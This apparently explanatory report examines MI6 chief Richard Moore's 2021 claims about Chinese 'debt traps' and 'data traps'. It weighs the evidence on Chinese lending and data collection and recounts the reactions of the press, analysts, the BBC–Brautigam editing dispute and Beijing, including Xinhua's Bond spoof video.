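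Some loan contracts give the lender leverage from the start. In Angola, as Brautigam described it, the state oil company sold oil to a Chinese company, part of the proceeds went into an account at China Eximbank, and the bank took its repayments from there. By her count, Chinese banks have used such arrangements in only eight or nine African countries, all of them risky borrowers. The International Monetary Fund dislikes them because they put the Chinese bank ahead of other creditors. They also prevent a government in crisis from spending that oil money on food or medicine first.

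Most loan contracts from China's two main policy banks contain confidentiality clauses, according to the Lowy Institute's *Peak repayment* (2025), which cites a study of 100 Chinese contracts by Anna Gelpern and colleagues. Journalists and members of parliament in the borrowing country may therefore be unable to find out what their government has promised, which makes it harder for them to object. This is close to Moore's point about having no recourse to courts or a free press, although here some of the missing scrutiny is in the borrowing country.

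The Australian institute's figures also show that the problem has grown since Moore spoke. Developing countries were due to pay China $35 billion in 2025, including $22 billion from 75 of the poorest and most vulnerable. Chinese loans typically allow three to five years before repayments of the principal begin, so the lending boom of the mid-2010s led to a peak in repayments about a decade later. New lending had fallen to around $7 billion a year. In 54 of the 120 countries with data, payments to China exceeded combined payments to the Paris Club, which includes the main Western government lenders.

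The Lowy Institute, whose study had funding from the Australian government, nevertheless found "limited evidence" that China had intended to create these difficulties. It found clearer signs that politics influences whom China lends to. Honduras, Nicaragua, Solomon Islands, Burkina Faso and the Dominican Republic all switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, and reports of Chinese loans to each followed within 18 months. These loans look like rewards, which a government can accept knowingly. They become a source of pressure if the government later wants to change its mind and still owes the money.

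Large debts can also weaken the lender. Brautigam noted that the more a country owes, the more a default hurts the creditor, and Beijing risks losing friends if it presses too hard. A country can depend on China without being poor or in debt to it, if its companies do business there. Feldstein (2026) recalls how Beijing forced Lotte, one of South Korea's largest companies, out of the Chinese market after Seoul agreed to host an American missile-defence system.

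In *Dependence not debt-trap diplomacy*, a commentary on Brautigam's work, the geographer Pádraig Carmody (2020) agrees that the popular charge is largely unjustified but argues that African countries are becoming more dependent on China. Moore used the word "dependency" at the IISS, and it fits the evidence about lending better than "debt trap", the term he used on the radio.

### What a data trap would be

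Suppose a government hires a foreign company that runs its hospital records cheaply and well. The company can see who is ill, which officials have expensive treatments and where they live, and the law in its home country may require it to share this information with the government there. If the hospitals later change supplier, they cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy, so the government has no way to take back the data as it could pay off a loan.

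The phrase "data traps" was new to Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who had studied the subject for years. She told Quartz it was "a useful way of encapsulating the problem". In her view, the problem was that democracies did not realise data had strategic value. She was less concerned with famous apps such as TikTok than with dull services and records that look harmless but become revealing when combined.

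Hoffman's example was Global Tone Communications Technology (GTCOM), a Chinese company with government links that sells machine translation, speech recognition and interpreting for events as large as the Olympics. She found that it also collects bulk data in dozens of languages and supplies it to Chinese state agencies, which use it for military intelligence and propaganda. This does not require theft, because such data can come from "normal business data exchanges", as she told the US Congress in November 2021.

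China's own conduct supports the premise that such data matter. In April 2020 its leaders officially classed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital. Quartz reports that Beijing's investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi reflected a fear that foreigners might obtain critical Chinese data. By the same reasoning, records of taxi journeys in other countries, such as Kenya, are sensitive too.

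The GTCOM case shows how data can reach the Chinese state, but Moore also claimed that losing control of data erodes a country's sovereignty. The best evidence for this would be a government that changed a decision because of what Beijing knew about its people, which the GTCOM case does not show. Such pressure might well stay secret, since neither side would gain from publicising it. The claim is therefore hard to test, which is a reason to treat the data trap for now as a plausible risk rather than an established practice.

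### The vaccine example

Moore gave a more specific example in his Prague speech of July 2023. He said China offers ambitious deals that look too good to be true and often are. According to Moore, when China sold Covid vaccines abroad, it "often ensured" that buyers would have to share their vaccination data with Beijing, a condition he thought "should ring alarm bells".

Moore named no country and quoted no contract, and The Record's *Head of MI6 warns that China is setting 'data traps' for partners* adds neither, so the example as he presented it depends on MI6's word. He also didn't say what the data contained, which is the most important detail. A vaccine maker has an ordinary reason to ask how well its product works and what side effects it has. Totals by age group would answer that question and give Beijing little leverage over anyone. A file of named citizens with their identity numbers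 and medical histories would be far more dangerous. A published contract could show which kind of data China had asked for.

Moore suggested another motive for collecting data on this scale. AI systems need enormous quantities of it, he said, and China had added to its huge collections at home by "hoovering up others abroad". Western agencies want large data sets for similar reasons. The Record mentions an independent report in which GCHQ complained that others had beaten it to a new counter-terrorism tool because it could not lawfully get the data to train a model in time. For Moore, the difference was that the law could stop GCHQ, while the Chinese authorities were "not hugely troubled" by personal privacy.

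### The Chinese embassy's reply

The Chinese embassy in London answered both charges on 3 December 2021. Its statement, published by China Daily as *Embassy spokesperson's comment on the remarks by the UK side* (2021), said that Moore was relying on "false intelligence" and that "not a single country" had fallen into a debt trap by borrowing from China. The research on Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Africa largely supports this denial if a debt trap means a deliberate scheme to seize assets. But the denial is wrong if the term means debts to China that a country cannot manage, since the Lowy Institute names Laos, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia as recent cases of distress in which China was the largest bilateral creditor.

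The embassy also said that China had put off more debt repayments than any other member of the G20, the group of large economies that agreed to suspend payments from poor countries during the pandemic. This is believable, since China was the largest bilateral creditor and had the most to put off. In *China, Africa, and the Debt Service Suspension Initiative*, Shinn (2023) reports that a study by Brautigam and Yufan Huang found that China had played its part fairly well. China suspended $4.2 billion in repayments in 2020 and 2021, but the borrowers still had to find the money later, when their other repayments were also rising.

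The embassy's claim that China does not "seek any political benefits" from its cooperation is the least convincing part of the reply. Even Brautigam, who rejects the debt-trap story, told The Wire China that Beijing asks its partners to side with it on matters such as Taiwan and the Dalai Lama. The loans that followed the switches of diplomatic recognition are also evidence that China seeks political benefits.

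On data, the embassy called China "a main victim of cyber theft" and compared Britain to a thief who cries "stop thief". This answered a charge of hacking, but Moore had described data that governments give away themselves. The embassy offered China's Global Initiative on Data Security as a solution, saying the initiative called on states to oppose the theft of important data from other countries. Opposing theft would not address a case in which a health ministry signs a contract to share its vaccination records.

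## How did the press, analysts and Beijing respond?

The first reports on 30 November 2021 focused on technology companies and James Bond because journalists had received extracts on those subjects in advance. In a typical story, which Malay Mail ran in Malaysia, the news agency AFP opened by reporting that Britain's intelligence agencies must "shed their culture of secrecy", and quoted Moore's line about Q. AFP mentioned "hostile states" and "adversaries" but not China. Its opening also overstated Moore's position. He wanted MI6 to be more open about some things so that it could keep others secret.

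At least one line changed between the extracts and the speech. The AFP story quotes Moore as saying, "We cannot hope to replicate the global tech industry", so MI6 has to "tap into" it. Reports of the delivered speech quote him as saying, "We cannot match the scale and resources", and then that MI6 should ask the industry for help. The meaning is much the same, though the second version is a little humbler. The change mainly helps identify which version a report used. Black, in *MI6 chief gives rare public insight into the state of the world*, wrote after the event but still used "tap into", so he had probably kept some of the morning's material. Professional Security linked to the transcript and quoted a plainer sentence from it, in which Moore said MI6 was "pursuing partnerships with the tech community".

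### How China took over the headlines

Nick Robinson's interview on the *Today* programme gave reporters a different story, and the speech's long passage on China kept that story going. When AFP described the speech again five weeks later, in Courthouse News' *Chinese spy spoof draws rare response from MI6 chief*, it still quoted the "single greatest priority" and the "debt traps" but left out the appeal to technology firms.

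The Economist, in *Britain's chief spook sees China as the main intelligence threat*, said it would have been "unthinkable" for the head of MI6 to rank China first ten years earlier, when David Cameron's government was courting Chinese trade and investment. By 2021 a government review had called China a "systemic challenge", Britain had begun removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks, and the navy had sent an aircraft carrier to Asia. On this account, Moore was following a change the government had already made. The magazine thought his most urgent warning concerned science and technology, especially China's exports of surveillance equipment. Ian Black, a British journalist, thought the main message of both appearances was that the agencies needed to work more with technology companies. Both readings are fair, since Moore used China's technology as a reason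 for seeking those companies' help.

Some writers combined remarks that Moore had made separately. John Humphrys, a former presenter of *Today*, wrote about the interview and the speech for the polling company YouGov. He wrote that China lures poor countries into its traps so that it can "harvest data from around the world", but Moore had applied those words to China's abilities in AI, not to its reason for lending. Humphrys also wrote that the traps threatened "our sovereignty", although Moore had addressed most of his warning to other countries and said that Britain was alert to the danger.

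### Openness or publicity?

Humphrys was more illuminating about MI6's dealings with journalists. In the late 1980s an anonymous caller invited him to lunch with a very important person, who turned out to be C, the head of MI6. Humphrys had to promise never to tell anyone, and he could use what he heard only without naming the source. He had a similar lunch with a later chief shortly after the Iraq war. So MI6 was briefing the press long before Moore went on the radio, but now the public could hear who was talking. This is a gain, because people can check a claim with a name attached and hold the speaker accountable for it.

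Humphrys still wondered why Moore was sharing his worries publicly. He cited Gordon Corera, the BBC's security correspondent, who gave largely the same reasons as Moore and added that spy chiefs know the public has become less trusting of secrecy. The Economist suggested that Moore was "unusually communicative" because he had spent years working openly as a diplomat.

Dan Lomas made the fullest case for the new openness in his commentary for RUSI. In the past, the agencies relied on ministers to praise them. Lomas thought this had become risky, because only 33% of people in a 2019 Hansard Society study said they had confidence in the government, against 74% for the military and 62% for the judiciary. The agencies did better than the politicians, with 58% of respondents in a YouGov poll having a "great deal" or "some" trust in them and 23% having little or none. Lomas concluded that the agencies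 should speak for themselves. He added that most people know little about what they do and won't visit a website or read a parliamentary committee's report to find out, so the agencies need to be in the headlines when nothing has gone wrong.

The polls suggest that an intelligence chief is a more credible advocate for MI6 than a minister, but they give weaker support to the claim that telling the public more will increase its trust. If most people trust the agencies while knowing little about them, learning more could instead reduce that trust. Polls taken before and after a speech like Moore's would be better evidence, but Lomas had none.

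Lomas acknowledged failures in the agencies' public outreach. An MI6 recruitment site called GeeksLikeYou, full of references to *Star Wars* and an old Bond video game, had recently prompted a TikTok user to ask, "Which boomer signed off on this?" Observers were sceptical when MI5 joined Instagram and its head spoke of "being more open". Lomas wrote that the agencies had become more of a "brand".

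His examples also give some support to the sceptics. In the weeks around Moore's speech, a GCHQ director took calls from listeners on BBC radio, the head of MI5 urged readers of The Sun to consider a career at the agency, and a senior MI5 officer known only as Director K told The Telegraph that the Official Secrets Act needed an overhaul. Director K was using publicity to lobby for a stronger law against hostile states. The cause may be good, but readers had little way to question an anonymous officer.

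Thomas Joscelyn wrote in The Dispatch that democracies need some secret capabilities. He then raised the harder questions of which ones they need and how elected representatives should ensure proper oversight. He thought Moore was "clearly sensitive" to these questions. Moore's willingness to speak doesn't answer them, though, because a service can give frequent speeches and still withhold information from Parliament.

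MI6's openness looks more substantial where the service wanted something from outsiders. The Economist noted that it had struggled for years to recruit a wider range of people. Moore had already apologised for the old rule barring gay people from intelligence work when he told The Economist's podcast that he wanted "to be the last chief selected from an all male, white, straight shortlist". The public could later check whether that happened, which it cannot do with most of what an intelligence chief says.

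Technology companies had reason to welcome the speech. Saj Huq, director of innovation at Plexal, a centre for cyber start-ups in east London, told Professional Security that he supported Moore's call for closer work with the private sector. Plexal already helped the National Cyber Security Centre direct start-ups towards government problems, so it stood to gain from more such work. But Huq talked about protecting businesses, power networks and food supplies from attack, whereas Moore mostly wanted tools for running agents abroad, and a company that is good at the first may have nothing to offer for the second. Huq also said start-ups would need "insights, feedback and data" from government in return, which are the things a secret service finds hardest to give.

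Black pointed out that some large partnerships already existed. In October 2021 it emerged that MI6, MI5 and GCHQ had signed a cloud computing deal with Amazon, which casts some doubt on Moore's description of outside help as a "sea-change". Black also noted that Britain's adversaries would be listening to the speech, and wondered whether Moore intended them to. If he did, that would help explain why he was so specific about Russia and Taiwan and so vague about MI6's own tools.

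### The BBC and Deborah Brautigam

*Today* returned to the subject the morning after Moore's appearances, with Karin von Hippel, then director-general of RUSI, as a guest (RUSI, *Karin von Hippel on 'debt traps and data traps'*, 2021). The programme also played a clip of Deborah Brautigam, an American scholar who regards the debt trap as a myth, in which she sounded as though she believed in it.

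Brautigam published a complaint on her research centre's website. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, retold it at length in Huanqiu's *非洲观察丨BBC故意抹黑中国被美国学者无情揭穿*, whose title accuses the BBC of deliberately smearing China. According to this account, a BBC journalist telephoned her from London on 30 November to ask about "debt-trap diplomacy". She explained why she considered it baseless, and mentioned Montenegro, Kenya and Zambia as places where the press had spread fears without evidence. An hour later a second journalist rang to record short answers from her on what the term meant, what had happened in Sri Lanka or elsewhere, and why the evidence did not support the idea.

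On 1 December, British colleagues warned Brautigam that the BBC seemed to have edited the recording. When she listened, she found that the programme had kept her explanation of the conventional idea and dropped everything she said against it. The clip also followed a question nobody had asked her, about how to counter the practice. Von Hippel then developed the case Brautigam had rejected. CCTV described von Hippel as a former adviser to the Trump administration and did not mention that she ran RUSI.

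Brautigam reported in an update on 2 December that the BBC had apologised to her. The BBC blamed an "inexperienced producer", according to The China Africa Project's *China Grabs on to Deborah Brautigam’s Frustration With the BBC*. In a published correction, the BBC acknowledged that she had explained why the idea had little basis in fact and that the programme had cut her explanation.

Inexperience could well explain a bad edit, and nothing in Brautigam's account proves malice. But the added question suggests a further problem, because it assumed that debt traps exist, as Moore had said the day before. The item built on that assumption included a definition of the term but left out an expert's view that it was wrong. The BBC was right to call a leading critic, but that makes the result worse, because it recorded her rebuttal and then gave its audience the opposite impression.

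The Hong Kong columnist Alex Lo wrote in the South China Morning Post article *How MI6 and BBC spread China's debt trap myth* that spymasters everywhere are "in the business of dissimulation", yet British media from the BBC to the Daily Mail took Moore's words "as gospel". He was particularly annoyed by a claim from the radio interview that debt had given China the use of ports which could become naval bases. Humphrys reported the claim more strongly, saying China had been able to "acquire" the ports. The difference matters because a Chinese company did obtain a long lease at Hambantota in Sri Lanka, but China did not seize the port for an unpaid debt.

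Lo was right that much of the coverage was credulous. Humphrys supported Moore's claim with the cases of Hambantota and Uganda's international airport, which China had supposedly tried to grab over a £150 million loan. He cited a parliamentary inquiry that found onerous conditions in the contract, including possible forfeiture of the airport. He did not mention that Uganda's authorities, according to Huanqiu, had called the reports "pure rumour". They said the airport's revenue would go into an account that the Chinese side could inspect, and called this a normal term in a commercial loan. A fair account would have included the denial. In January 2022, AFP was still defining debt traps as China "extracting concessions such as the use of ports" from countries in default, without mentioning that this was disputed.

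Lo went too far in writing that the BBC "went out of its way" to twist Brautigam's words, because he had no way of knowing the BBC's intention. Some journalists also did more than repeat Moore. Quartz, for instance, asked an independent researcher what a "data trap" might be.

### Beijing's replies

On 1 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that the remarks distorted facts, smeared China's policies and were "full of cold-war mentality", according to Global Times' *UK MI6’s China-related remarks deliberately distort facts, provoke ideological confrontation* (2021). He added that China's defence policy was defensive and that the country developed its forces purely to protect national security. Two days later, the Chinese embassy in London said that Moore was relying on "false intelligence", China Daily reported.

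The BBC's mistake then gave Beijing stronger grounds for criticism. On 7 December another foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, accused the broadcaster of "maliciously" editing an American scholar to smear China, and CGTN's *MOFA* put the nickname "Biased Broadcasting Corporation" in its headline. The BBC had already apologised, which CCTV's account had mentioned but CGTN's short report of Zhao's attack did not. The China Africa Project found that the story had spread on Twitter especially among pro-China users who already disliked the BBC's reporting on Xinjiang. These users treated Brautigam's complaint about one broadcast as evidence against everything the BBC said about China.

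Beijing also responded with a comedy video. The state news agency Xinhua posted the four-and-a-half-minute *No Time to Die Laughing* on 4 January 2022, presenting it as leaked footage of a secret meeting. Two British spies named James Pond and Black Window arrive at a castle and discuss a file on Chinese espionage, until they realise that it describes the United States. The CIA, which has tapped Pond's phone, warns him against buying a Huawei and gives him a phone of its own. "To be America's enemy is dangerous," he says. "But to be America's friend is fatal."

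The video made one serious accusation among its jokes. *MI6 chief thanks China for 'free publicity' after James Bond spoof* (Sullivan, 2022) quotes Pond calling it "pathetic" to use the "fictional Chinese debt trap and data trap" as an excuse for a massive budget. Intelligence agencies do benefit when governments fear their adversaries, so it is reasonable to ask whether they exaggerate. But we can't tell from the motive whether a particular warning is true, and Xinhua offered no evidence about loans or data.

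Moore replied on Twitter with a link to his speech, thanking Xinhua for its interest "and the unexpected free publicity!" The speech does not contain the phrase "data traps", which he had used only on the radio. Sullivan dates the reply to Wednesday evening and AFP to Thursday, probably because AFP was reporting from Beijing, where it was already Thursday.

Moore had little reason to object to the Bond theme, since he used it himself. *Forget James Bond*, an article on public perceptions of British intelligence, notes that he tweeted "#ForgetJamesBond" in January 2021. By November, he was using Q to explain his technology policy. Bond attracts attention that MI6 wants, but also brings stereotypes it is trying to get rid of. Moore's predecessor, Alex Younger, had called himself "conflicted about Bond" and complained that the films gave people a false idea of who could join MI6. He also reportedly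 visited the film set and gave Ralph Fiennes, who plays M, one of the chief's green-ink pens.

Beijing also invoked Bond when Britain accused Christine Lee of seeking political influence on China's behalf, about a week after Moore's tweet. China responded that the British had seen too many 007 films, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China says UK spy claims against Christine Lee a result of watching* (2022).
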